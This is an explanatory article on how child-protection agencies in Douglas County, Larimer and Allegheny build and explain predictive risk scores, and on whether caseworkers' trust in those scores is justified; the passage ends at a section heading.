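# Explaining Predictive Risk Scores to Caseworkers: Justified Trust or Mere Confidence

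## What a caseworker's risk score says, and when trust in it is justified

A predictive risk score is a number that a computer calculates from past records to rank people or families by the estimated chance of some future event. Public agencies use such scores where staff have more cases than they can investigate. The most prominent example in the United States is child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025), a study of a field trial in Colorado, reports about four million calls alleging maltreatment nationwide each year. For each call, staff have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report without investigating ("screen out"). In some counties, they now see a score from 1 to 20 when they decide, which represents the estimated chance that the child will be removed from home, usually into foster care, within two years.

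An agency that introduces a risk score has to explain it to staff, and does so through manuals, training sessions and demonstrations on example cases. This may make staff more confident in the score without making them better at judging when to rely on it. That judgment depends first on what the score means.

### Where agencies use these scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in 2016. An April 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas among the places with similar tools. Los Angeles has since extended its pilot office by office. The last regional office joined in June 2026, according to *Report Addendum No.1 July 2026* (2026) from the county's Department of Children and Family Services.

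Estimates of how many US child welfare agencies use predictive risk tools differ. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) write in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that agencies in many counties use them, including in most major metropolitan areas. A StateScoop news report, *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, counts only a handful of adopters. Definitions may explain part of the gap. About two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a risk checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand, and a loose count of "risk tools" could include it. Far fewer places are known to compute a score from records.

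The federal government is funding wider use of predictive analytics in child welfare. On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees federal child welfare funding, announced $6 million for pilots. ACF (2026) presented the money as a way to bring to the state level what counties had already tested. The official notice, ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects expected to start on 30 September. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop reports that only some of the projects concern hotline calls, while others deal with foster placements, permanency or paperwork. Nebraska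 plans a statewide platform covering everything from early risk to reunification, and has committed to building it in-house, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026).

### From the hotline call to the decision

Suppose a teacher in Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, calls the hotline on a Tuesday afternoon about a seven-year-old who has come to school hungry all week. A hotline worker records the allegation and lists the people in the household. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the county handles such reports. If the teacher had described a serious injury or an immediate threat, the county would have responded at once. It would have had no score to use, because the state's computer system matches new reports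 to old records only overnight. This report waits until Wednesday morning, when a RED ("Read, Evaluate, Direct") team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers reviews the previous day's reports together. Before the county adopted the scoring tool, about 85% of reports went to a RED team.

The team discusses the allegation, looks up the family's history and reaches a decision before anyone opens the score. Team members can then change or keep their decision, and a supervisor approves the result. The county chose this order after a four-week trial in which teams tried using the score both before and after discussion. One worry was that teams would stop thinking if they saw a high score first. If the team screens the report in, the investigator who visits the family does not receive the score.

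Other counties introduce the score at different points in the process. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, which Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer, someone reads the allegation aloud, a team member (usually the supervisor) looks up each child's score, and the team then deliberates. In Allegheny, the call screener runs the tool, and the software preselects a decision in some cases. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software preselects "screen in". If the score is 12 or less and every child is aged seven or over, it preselects "screen out". Supervisors can override both defaults, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services says they regularly do.

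*Sibyl* (2021) describes screening meetings that researchers observed in a Colorado county. Each report took five to ten minutes, and the decision came after a minute or two of discussion. Any explanation of the score has to fit into that time or come well before it.

### From old records to a number between 1 and 20

To build the Douglas County tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues assembled 221,519 records from the Denver area and Larimer County, one for each child on each report between January 2015 and September 2016. They dropped 41 race-related variables, which left 460 per record. Of these, 218 concern public benefits such as cash assistance, 155 concern earlier contact with child protection and juvenile justice, 51 give the ages and genders of the people on the report, 26 describe who is on the current report (how many alleged victims, how many other adults), and ten count active cases.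 For every record, the developers also knew whether removal followed within 24 months.

Logistic regression turns these facts into a probability by adding them up with weights:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

Here p is the probability of removal, each x is a fact about the family and each b is the weight on that fact. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the sum. In an invented example, the starting value b₀ is −4, which on its own gives a probability of 1.8%. A report within the last three months adds 0.8, and a sibling's earlier foster placement adds 1.2. The sum is then −2, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%.

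With 460 facts to choose from, an unrestrained model would also fit accidents of the training data. The developers therefore used a version called the lasso, which looks for the weights that best fit past outcomes while charging a price for their total size:

minimise: prediction error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₆₀|)

The larger λ is, the more weights fall to exactly zero, which removes the facts they apply to from the calculation. The team trained the model on about 70% of the records, settled on a λ of roughly 0.0009 and tested the result on the rest. XGBoost, a more complex method that combines hundreds of decision trees, ranked the test cases more accurately. The developers still chose the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret, which also makes the score easier to explain to staff.

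The developers then sorted the predicted probabilities and divided them into twenty equal groups, so that the lowest 5% score 1 and the highest 5% score 20. They set the cut-offs using data from all of greater Denver, where families have more recorded risk on average than in Douglas County, so more of Douglas County's children get low scores. Each child on a report gets a score, and the highest becomes the report's score.

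A model can rank children well by risk and still give poor probabilities, so developers check the two separately. How well a model ranks is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUC. If we pick at random one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the first child the higher risk estimate. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for the Larimer model, so in roughly one such pair out of four, the child who did not enter foster care had the higher estimate.

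A risk score is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcome occurs. For example, if the score is calibrated, about 14 in 100 children shown as 14% on the screen are removed. Halving every probability would ruin calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the children would stay in the same order. A model that gave every child the average rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish one child's risk from another's. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that removal rates at a given score were the same for Black and Hispanic children as for others in the Denver test data, and on that basis they call the tool well calibrated across groups.

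### What a score of 20 amounts to

The percentages behind the bands are easier to judge as counts. In the table, the Douglas County figures come from Eiermann and colleagues, and the Larimer figures come from Grimon and Mills. Both tools are assumed to be well calibrated.

| County | Score | Of 100 children: removal within two years | Of 100 children: no removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | 20 | 35 | 65 |
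| Douglas | below 9 | fewer than 5 | more than 95 |
| Larimer | 20 | 48 | 52 |
| Larimer | 15 | 14 | 86 |
| Larimer | 1 | fewer than 1 | more than 99 |

About two in three children with the highest possible score in Douglas County, and slightly more than half in Larimer, are not removed from their homes, so a caseworker who expects removal at that score will be wrong more often than right. A score of 15 means a 14 in 100 chance of removal, though 15 out of 20 sounds like 75 in 100.

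The scores are still informative. In Larimer, a child who scores 20 is more than ninety times as likely to be removed as a child who scores 1. A 35% estimate is well calibrated if, of every 100 children who receive it, 35 are removed and 65 stay at home. The team is also deciding whether to visit, which requires far less evidence than removing a child. But the score is a rank, so its meaning depends on the population used to set the cut-offs. A 20 means a 35% chance of removal on one side of the Denver area and a 48% chance further north. Both tools display the percentage as well as the score, but in Larimer the percentage was in a corner of the screen, and the teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

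### What the number leaves out

Developers use removal, a decision made by agencies and courts, as a proxy for harm because much harm to children is never recorded. Removal and harm don't always match, since a child may suffer badly without anyone stepping in, and two agencies may treat the same household differently. To test how well the proxy works, Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at 432 children who later had a severe, near-fatal or fatal incident on file. About 27% of these cases had scored 19 or 20, the top two bands, on a report more than 60 days earlier, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Only 5.8% had scored in the bottom quarter. The score therefore picks up some of the danger, but nearly three quarters of the cases had never reached the top two bands.

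In the same check, children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident. The ratio was 5.6 for Hispanic children and 1.4 for Black children, and the confidence interval for Black children, 0.5 to 3.9, is consistent with no difference. The numbers are small and the groups' intervals overlap, so the gap between groups may be due to chance, but the developers still recommend telling call screeners about it. A score that is equally well calibrated for every group on removals can still be a weaker guide to serious injury in one of them.

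The screening decision also affects the outcome that the model predicts, a problem central to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). A visit may bring help that keeps a family together, or it may uncover conditions that lead to a removal. The final Douglas County model targets removal "within 24 months if screened in", but the short description that staff and the public usually see omits "if screened in". A caseworker could easily read 35% as the danger if the county does nothing, but the developers modelled what happens after an investigation.

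Neither tool takes the current allegation into account. The Douglas County model includes past allegations and the number of people on the current report, but not what the caller described. The hungry seven-year-old would score the same if the teacher had reported a bruise. Grimon and Mills give two cases that workers in Larimer discussed in training. In the first, a child has no history but there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, so state law requires an investigation whatever the score. In the second, a child has a long history and will probably score high, but the team should still screen the report out if the new complaint does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

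The model does not use the allegation itself, which affects how much weight the developers' case for the tool deserves. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old Douglas County reports, they found that staff had screened in 46% of the children with a score of 1 and screened out over 40% of those with a score of 20, and they call both shares excessive. Some of those decisions were surely mistakes. Of the screened-out children with a 20, 27% were reported again and went into placement within two years, compared with only 0.3% of the screened-in children with a 1. But staff had heard the allegation, so a disagreement with the score is not by itself an error.

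Finally, the score depends on how complete the underlying records are. The county's matching rule linked a person to past files only if first name, last name, Social Security number and date of birth all agreed. If a caller doesn't know a stepfather's date of birth, the calculation can omit his whole history, and the team will see a low score that looks ordinary.

### Trust, confidence and reliance

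In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that much later research builds on, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as an attitude, the belief that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A caseworker relies on the score when it affects her decision. She can do so without trusting it, for instance because a supervisor will ask why she ignored a score of 19. She can also trust the score and never use it. Confidence here means how sure a person feels, or says they are, about the tool or their own understanding of it. It is the easiest of the three to measure, since a questionnaire after a training session is enough, but an agency that measures only confidence learns little about trust or reliance.

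Lee and See say that trust should match what the automation can do. They call this match calibration, which differs from the calibration of a score. They also say trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes by a fair amount when capability changes. A worker who trusts every score to the same moderate degree may be right on average but has very poor resolution.

The model of decision-making in Grimon and Mills gives a way to put numbers on this. A worker wants to know a child's true risk r and has only a noisy indication of it, m. The best estimate mixes that indication with the average risk α of all children:

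estimate = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = variance of r / (variance of r + variance of the noise)

The weight γ is the reliability of the indication. If true risk varies between children with a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, γ is 0.8 and the worker should mostly follow what she sees. If the noise variance rises to 4, γ falls to 0.5. Grimon and Mills apply the formula to the worker's whole picture of a case, but the same logic applies to any single piece of evidence, including a risk score. The weight the score deserves depends on the actual noise. The worker's confidence is not part of the formula, and it can be high even when the score is noisy.

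Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues add a causal condition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They consider trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. The test is to imagine making the system worse and ask whether trust would fall. If a county's model began producing random scores, staff who trusted it because they had compared scores with later outcomes would eventually lose that trust. Those who trusted it because they liked the trainer and the on-screen dial would keep trusting it, so their trust was never warranted, even while the model worked. Jacovi and colleagues also argue that to trust a system is always to trust that it will do a particular thing. A caseworker may have good grounds to trust the score as a ranking of long-run removal risk but none to trust it as a judgement on this week's allegation.

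Trust in the tool is justified when it rests on what makes the tool reliable and would fall if the tool became less reliable. A single outcome can't show whether the tool was reliable in a given case, because even with perfect calibration, about 65 of every 100 children scored at 35% will stay at home. But on the morning of the decision, a team can check the two conditions for reliability, which are that the records are complete and that the question is about history and long-run risk. The table compares trust against those conditions.

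| | Score reliable for the case | Score unreliable for the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker trusts it** | Appropriate reliance. The allegation is vague, the family's files are fully matched, and a 20 prompts the team to read four earlier reports closely before deciding. | Overreliance. The team screens out on a score of 2, but the stepfather's date of birth was missing and his history never entered the calculation. |
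| **Worker distrusts it** | Underreliance. The team waves away a 19 because the complaint sounds minor, and nobody opens the history that produced the number. | Appropriate distrust. A child with no records describes sexual abuse, and the team sets the score of 1 aside. |

ACF's notice lists support for "workforce adoption and utilization" among the aims of its grants. Adoption covers both cells in the top row of this table. A worker who trusts every score and a worker who checks the records first will make the same decision whenever the score deserves to be followed, so a supervisor who watches only those cases cannot tell the two workers apart. Their decisions can differ when the score should not be followed, such as when the stepfather's file is missing.

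## How staff come to understand a score

A team will look for the stepfather's missing file only if somebody on it knows that the score depends on matched records. Caseworkers can learn this in training, but they also form beliefs about a score by using it every day, hearing what colleagues say about it and noticing how managers react when staff disagree with it. Some already have a low opinion of office technology when they start the job.

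Eiermann and colleagues could observe such beliefs directly because Douglas County filmed its RED teams for them soon after the tool arrived. The county had randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score as part of a larger trial of the tool's effect on decisions. Of 52 filmed meetings, 41 produced usable recordings, which cover 207 reports. The transcripts capture what people said while they were deciding, which is better evidence than what they recall in interviews. However, the staff knew they were being filmed, and the recordings cover only the early use of one tool in one county.

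### What the Douglas County teams knew

Every caseworker on the teams had attended a mandatory three-hour training. The trainers explained that the score came from past child welfare referrals and public benefits records, that it left out the current report, and that no score required a team to act, but they did not teach the technical details. Usually one person in the room could explain what a score meant. Others did not know which records went into it or what the number stood for, and one said only that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors." Some admitted that they had not read the training material, which staff compared to graduate students reading a paper's introduction, results and discussion and skipping the rest.

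In the meetings, a team spent about twelve minutes on each report: three on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegation and just under three on a first discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score.

The clearest mistake was to treat parents' criminal records as part of the score. Teams looked up the parents' court records along with the family's child welfare history and called both "priors". The Douglas County model uses no data on parents' criminal cases, but teams mostly overlooked this difference in discussion. Caseworkers expected a high score when a parent had a long criminal history. One explained a low score by saying that the only thing in the family's past was a drink-driving charge, which the model did not use.

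Teams discussed each report before opening the score, so they often guessed the number first. In one meeting a caseworker guessed 8, and a colleague called that fair but suggested 15. The caseworker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it wasn't too bad, and kept the guess at 8. Teams also guessed when there was no score to check, since the tool ran once a day at the close of business and missed some reports that came in after 5 pm.

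When the score matched the team's view, people remarked that it made sense and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. This is a weakness, because a score can match the team's view for a bad reason. If a team already inclined to screen out a report sees a 2, the score looks like confirmation, and nobody has a reason to ask whether the stepfather's history is missing from it.

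Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people because teams had to decide yes or no, and a number near 10 seemed to favour neither. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me," and another found such scores useless. A team that was undecided about a complicated report opened the score, saw an 8 and took it as a sign that the tool favoured neither decision. But in Douglas County fewer than 5 in 100 children with a score below 9 are removed from home within two years, so an 8 is a low estimate. The percentage was on the same screen, but in the transcripts caseworkers discussed only the 1-to-20 number, and no team chose a percentage above which it would investigate.

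Eiermann and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The number is more prominent on the screen, and the percentages differ so little across the middle of the scale that staff may not have found them meaningful. The example of the score of 8 favours the first explanation, since a team that had looked at the percentage would hardly have thought the score indicated little either way.

### How teams explained disagreement

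Caseworkers talked about the tool most when they disagreed with it, and mostly about its faults. Some said it put too much weight on the past. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because child protection had already investigated the earlier concerns. Others blamed a particular fact for the score. When a report alleged that the parents drank but added that they had been sober for two weeks, the team decided the score was too high "probably because of the alcohol." The trainers had told them that the tool did not use the current report, so alcohol could have raised the score only if older records also mentioned drinking. Caseworkers also complained that the tool lacked context, such as who really lived with the child or whether a social worker was already visiting.

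The score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had meant to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker reconsidered the child's lacerations, which could have been scratches, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and a caseworker said she was uncomfortable leaving the allegation screened out. The team messaged the colleagues who had the open case and proposed merging the two reports into one investigation. Both times a high score led caseworkers to reconsider evidence they already had, which is a reasonable way to use a score that doesn't take the allegation into account.

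To check the pattern, Eiermann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of the screening decision on the score:

log(odds of screening in) = a + β × score

They estimated β at −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72. At face value, each extra point on the scale barely changes the odds of an investigation, multiplying them by about 0.98. They interpreted this as confirming that the scores rarely led teams to reconsider.

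The regression is weaker evidence than the transcripts. With that standard error, a 95% interval for β runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, so the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about one sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1. The regression also compares different reports, but the question is what the same team would have done without the score, which the randomized trial tests better.

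The order of the meeting probably contributed. Douglas County teams decide before they open the score, so it comes across as a comment on a decision they have just made, and people tend to defend such decisions. Eiermann and colleagues saw no sign that caseworkers resisted the tool on principle or felt it threatened their authority.

### Working out the model in Allegheny County

The Douglas County teams were new to their tool, so some of their confusion might have worn off with time. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff in Allegheny County worked with a tool they had used for about five years. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They listened to 32 calls, seven of which led a screener to run the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions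 with it.

They concluded that four things influence how far workers rely on the score:

- what workers know about the case that the model does not include
- what they believe about the tool's abilities and limits
- the pressure they feel from the organisation
- their awareness that the tool predicts something other than what they have to decide

Most staff still knew very little about how the tool worked. A call screener compared using it to "religious faith," and one call screener asked the interviewer to explain it. Workers remembered a brief training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the result. The county publishes detailed documentation on the web, but it gave its own workers little information, partly because the tool's designers feared that people who knew the inputs would adjust them to get the score they wanted.

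Screeners investigated the scores themselves. They bet on what a score would be before running it, and they talked over surprising scores in their open-plan office, though officially each case belongs to one screener and one supervisor. Some experimented by leaving a relative out of the calculation, noting the score, then adding the relative and running it again.

An experiment like this is better than a guess because it shows how the model responds to a change, but the result is hard to interpret. Adding a father raises the number of parents on the report and also brings in his records, so the worker can't tell which moved the score. Sometimes the score changed for no visible reason. One supervisor ran the same case several times, apparently without changing anything, and saw the score drop from 14 to 7. Experiences like that led some workers to call the tool unreliable, a fair conclusion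 from what they could see.

Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' theories with the model's documentation.

| What Allegheny workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims score higher | Largely correct |
| More people on the report raise the score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it |
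| More use of public services raises the score | Partly correct: a record of substance abuse raised it slightly, a record of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
| The allegation makes little or no difference (some workers) | Wrong: the broad type of allegation had counted since 2018 |

The workers were mostly right about whether a factor raises or lowers a score, which is impressive given how little anyone had told them. It is not known whether they were also right about how much each factor affects it. This matters because someone who knows only that history, young children and large households raise a score can explain almost any high score afterwards, since most families who come to the agency's attention have at least one of these. One call screener admitted that staff keep assuming a single factor must be driving the score.

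These beliefs can also be true in one county and false in another. The type of allegation affects the score in Allegheny but not in Douglas County. Public benefits are the largest group of inputs in Douglas County, while Allegheny has stopped using welfare records. A caseworker who changes jobs, or who reads a news story about "the algorithm", can easily pick up a belief that is true of a different county's tool. The tool can also change within a county, so someone who had correctly learned in 2017 that welfare records counted in Allegheny was wrong two years later.

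Kawakami and colleagues doubt that withholding details of the score from staff prevented the problem the designers were worried about. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations so as not to raise it unfairly. The researchers also found that the secrecy left workers distrustful and poorly equipped to use the tool.

### What managers and earlier systems add

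Workers in Allegheny sometimes followed a score they did not believe. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but some felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. "Someone's watching," a supervisor said. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation, but they then watched her switch from screening out to screening in after she saw a high score that was still below the mandatory range. She said she had to recommend it. An agency that relies on interviews or questionnaires to learn whether staff use a score would have missed this.

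Supervisors also faced pressure to screen reports out. Caseworkers who had to visit the families complained to them about investigations that seemed pointless, and the supervisors found it hard to explain their decisions because caseworkers never see the score. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

Staff who overrode the high-risk protocol had to write down their reasons. The designers hoped this would make staff reflect and help identify bad scores. Workers found it tedious. Many got no reply, and those who did were often told why the score was right. Over time they discussed the tool less among themselves and said they disagreed with it less. They had given up on being heard, though a manager could mistake this for growing trust. Giving up also closed the only channel through which a worker's mistaken theory might have reached someone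 who could correct it.

A person's job also affects what they see in the tool. In *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) studied two county agencies where supervisors opened the score during team meetings. They reviewed 21 practice documents, observed the tool in use seven times and interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders. They then took their first findings to eleven focus groups with 39 people, some of whom had built or evaluated the tools. Staff, especially supervisors, saw the tool as a compelling source of extra information and accountability. But practitioners described technical difficulties, limited understanding of the tool, and scores that fitted poorly with the content of the report or the law.

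In a journal article from the same project, *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems*, Gibbs, Loper and colleagues (2024) report that differences between staff roles and the way information moves inside the agency were among the factors that affected how useful people found the tools. That fits the arrangement in the meetings. If only the supervisor opens the score, everyone else learns about it largely from what the supervisor chooses to say.

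Some staff have opinions about a tool before they see it. Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, interviewed thirteen people in British social work: five frontline practitioners, five in policy and three academics. All of them opposed algorithmic systems for making or supporting decisions about people, although four of the five practitioners had little experience of AI in their work. They had used plenty of other software, which they described as rigid and burdensome. Several interviewees said that managers or vendors had promised too much in the past. One recalled that a standardised child protection system from around 2010 had failed, and said the government had designed it without consulting any social workers.

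A bad record with earlier systems is a reason for caution, especially if the same managers are buying the next one. But distrust based on that record has the same defect as trust based on liking the trainer, because it would be just as strong if the new tool were excellent. It is hard to say from thirteen interviews how common this distrust is in Britain. The head of policy and research at the British Association of Social Workers personally invited nine of the participants, and the other four answered an advertisement in the association's bulletin.

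### Criticisms that were right

Caseworkers who object to a score are sometimes right. In Douglas County, they complained most that the model does not include the current allegation, which is true. One team was discussing a child who had been hurt in a fight with their mother. A caseworker said that they would investigate whatever the score was, and that without the family's priors it would have been a 1, because the tool could not take the injury into account. She was right about the injury but probably wrong about the priors, which were criminal. A supervisor who corrected her about the priors and concluded that she didn't understand the tool would have dismissed a good reason for ignoring a low score.

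Workers also catch errors in the inputs. An Allegheny call screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father's records. The father was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff screened the report in. Facts like these are fairly easy to check and bear directly on whether the score is reliable for the case.

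Other criticisms are harder to judge. Allegheny workers often discounted high scores in custody disputes, where parents report each other again and again. They were right that repeated reports raise the score. But Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether the workers can tell a malicious call from a sincere one, and a parent in a custody battle may also be telling the truth.

There is some evidence from employment services that staff have useful information a model lacks. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared ways of choosing which unemployed people in Flanders receive counselling. The counsellors making these choices appeared to have valuable private information about the job seekers. Child protection screeners usually know a family only through a phone call and a file, so their advantage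 could be smaller.

A caseworker may have good reason to set a score aside without having evidence that the score is wrong. One Douglas County team screened out a report of suspected neglect that had a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the score was inflated because the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had made it home from school. These were good reasons to think the allegation was minor, and the law may well have required the team to close the report. But they were not evidence that 19 was too high, because a family's long-run risk can be high even when the current allegation is minor.

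### Why experience corrects beliefs so slowly

Daily use makes staff better at predicting the tool's scores but teaches them much less about whether the tool's predictions are accurate. A caseworker who guesses a score finds out within seconds whether she was right, and Kawakami and colleagues report that Allegheny workers' guesses were often accurate. If she guesses what will happen to the child, she has to wait up to two years to find out, and she may never hear.

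The division of work makes this worse. In both counties, screeners see the score but don't visit the family, and the investigators who do visit don't see the score. Nobody sees both the score and the outcome unless the agency deliberately brings them together.

Even a caseworker who tracked outcomes would need many cases to check a score. Suppose a Douglas County caseworker suspects that a score of 20 usually overstates the risk, and she follows ten investigated children with that score for two years. If the official estimate of 35% is right, there is still about a 26% chance that two or fewer will be removed. If the true rate is only 20%, that chance is about 68%. Seeing two removals out of ten should make her a little more suspicious, but it would not come close to proving that the estimate is too high.

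A caseworker also won't see a fair sample of outcomes. The Douglas County model estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home if the county investigates, so only investigated reports can test its scores. When a team screens out a report with a score of 20 because it thinks the score is wrong, it never learns whether an investigation would have led to a removal. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

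The team learns Y₀ at best, and often not even that. In the old Douglas County records, 27% of the screened-out children who scored 20 were reported again and went into placement. For the other 73%, the team would have seen no such placement. Some of those families were surely fine. Others may have moved away, or may have gone on hurting a child without anybody calling. These cases all look the same to the team, and it is natural to count them as good decisions.

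Investigated families do have outcomes, but the visit itself can affect them. A sound high score may look like a false alarm because the visit prevented a removal, and a poor high score may look accurate because the visit led to one. An Allegheny call screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement is bound to increase the risk of removal because only the agency can remove a child.

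Public employment services are a useful comparison because their outcomes are known sooner. Portugal's service sorts unemployed people into low, medium and high risk of being out of work for twelve months or more, according to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022). The inputs include age, profession, time already spent unemployed and national economic trends. Job counsellors then assign people to retraining, job search classes or other support. A counsellor could in principle find out within a year whether a high-risk client had found work.

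But Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, found that achieving the promised benefits of data-driven decisions was complicated in this agency. They studied how far counsellors stay attached to decisions informed by a tool or detach themselves from them. Attachment could also affect learning, because a counsellor who sees the risk label as the agency's responsibility has less reason to find out later whether it was right.

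A caseworker's help can also change the outcome being predicted. In a field experiment, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, to direct effort towards people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs, but they put more effort into the people whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly, and those people then left unemployment even faster. A caseworker looking back over these cases would see that the people with short predictions had left quickly, and could reasonably conclude that the algorithm was very accurate, even though they left so quickly partly because of her own work.

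An agency can learn more from outcomes than any one caseworker can. It can pool hundreds of old reports at each score, wait out the two years, and show staff what happened, with separate results for families it investigated and families it did not. This would address the delay and the small number of cases each caseworker sees, but outcomes would still be missing for the families nobody visited.

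## What written documentation gives staff

An agency that pooled its outcomes would still need to publish them where staff would look. Agencies already write a good deal about their risk scores, but much of it is for readers other than caseworkers. Methodology reports and technical audits are for statisticians and evaluators, who want to know how the developers built the model and whether the tests were sound. Yearly disclosures and summary web pages are for the public. Caseworkers get manuals, job aids and training slides. A model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits, could suit any of these readers, depending on who writes it.

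### Checking the Douglas County report against a screener's needs

Vaithianathan and colleagues mention a "job aide" that Douglas County prepared for staff. Their own 37-page methodology report is for more technical readers. It includes about a page on the settings of two models the county does not use, for which they tried 162 and 192 combinations. The report shouldn't be judged as a staff manual, but anyone writing one would probably start from it, so it matters whether it includes the facts a screener needs and how easy they are to find.

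| What a screener needs | What the methodology report contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Removal within two years (page 4); the condition "if screened in" (page 14) | Present, but the condition is buried |
| Inputs and exclusions | Exclusion of the current allegation (page 11) and of race (page 14); a table of inputs (page 15); nothing on whether adults' criminal records count | Mostly present, with one serious gap |
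| Meaning of each score as a frequency | Charts of removal rates by score, split by group (pages 20–21); outcome percentages in the text for scores of 1 and 20 only | Buried |
| Errors by score and group | A chart of accuracy for the top tenth of scores (page 18); the link with fatal and near-fatal incidents by race and sex (page 27) | Buried, and the reader has to work out errors for most scores from the charts |
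| Age of the data | Reports from January 2015 to September 2016 (page 12), with two months missing (page 30) | Present, but the missing months are buried |
| Known failures | Missed record matches (page 28), details that staff add after the call (page 29), coding faults that monitoring could miss (page 33) | Buried |
| Date of the last change | Launch in February 2019, a version in use "as of September 2019", and "Version I", live as of January 2020 | No list of changes |

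The gap about criminal records matters because the RED teams mistakenly treated a parent's criminal past as part of the score, and reading the methodology report might not have corrected them. Its table of inputs includes "active cases (court cases and child welfare cases)", and an earlier page explains that teams look up Colorado court records during the meeting. A caseworker who read both passages could reasonably conclude that a parent's drink-driving conviction raises the score. One sentence stating that adults' criminal records do not count would have prevented this misreading.

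Knowing about some of the model's failures would also help a team that is about to make a decision. Suppose a caller doesn't mention an uncle who lives with the family, and an investigator adds him to the file two weeks later. The developers may have trained the model on a record that includes the uncle, but the live tool has to score the family without him. The model can therefore be more accurate on old records than it is when the team meets. Vaithianathan and colleagues used time stamps to look for such cases where they could, and acknowledge that the model needs another accuracy test on live data.

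Other faults could arise after launch. The developers track a 100-day average for each of the 460 inputs, and one of their checks raises an alert only when an average has stayed more than three standard deviations from its old level for 30 days. They chose a slow alarm because frequent false alerts lead people to ignore real ones, so a broken data field could distort scores for at least a month before this check detects it. A second, monthly check looks for sudden breaks. Neither check would detect an accidental swap of the codes for men and women if half the people in the data were men, because the average would stay the same. The developers give this example and expect that such a swap would badly damage accuracy. They write about alerting "the end user" to problems but do not specify whether this includes the RED teams.

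On page 26, in the middle of a statistical discussion, the developers advise warning screeners that the score's link with severe harm differs by race. The five key points they list from the staff training don't include this warning, although they present the list as only part of what the trainers covered.

A caseworker who learned the tool in February 2019 could not tell from the report whether the September version was the same model.

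### Using an algorithm without calling it one

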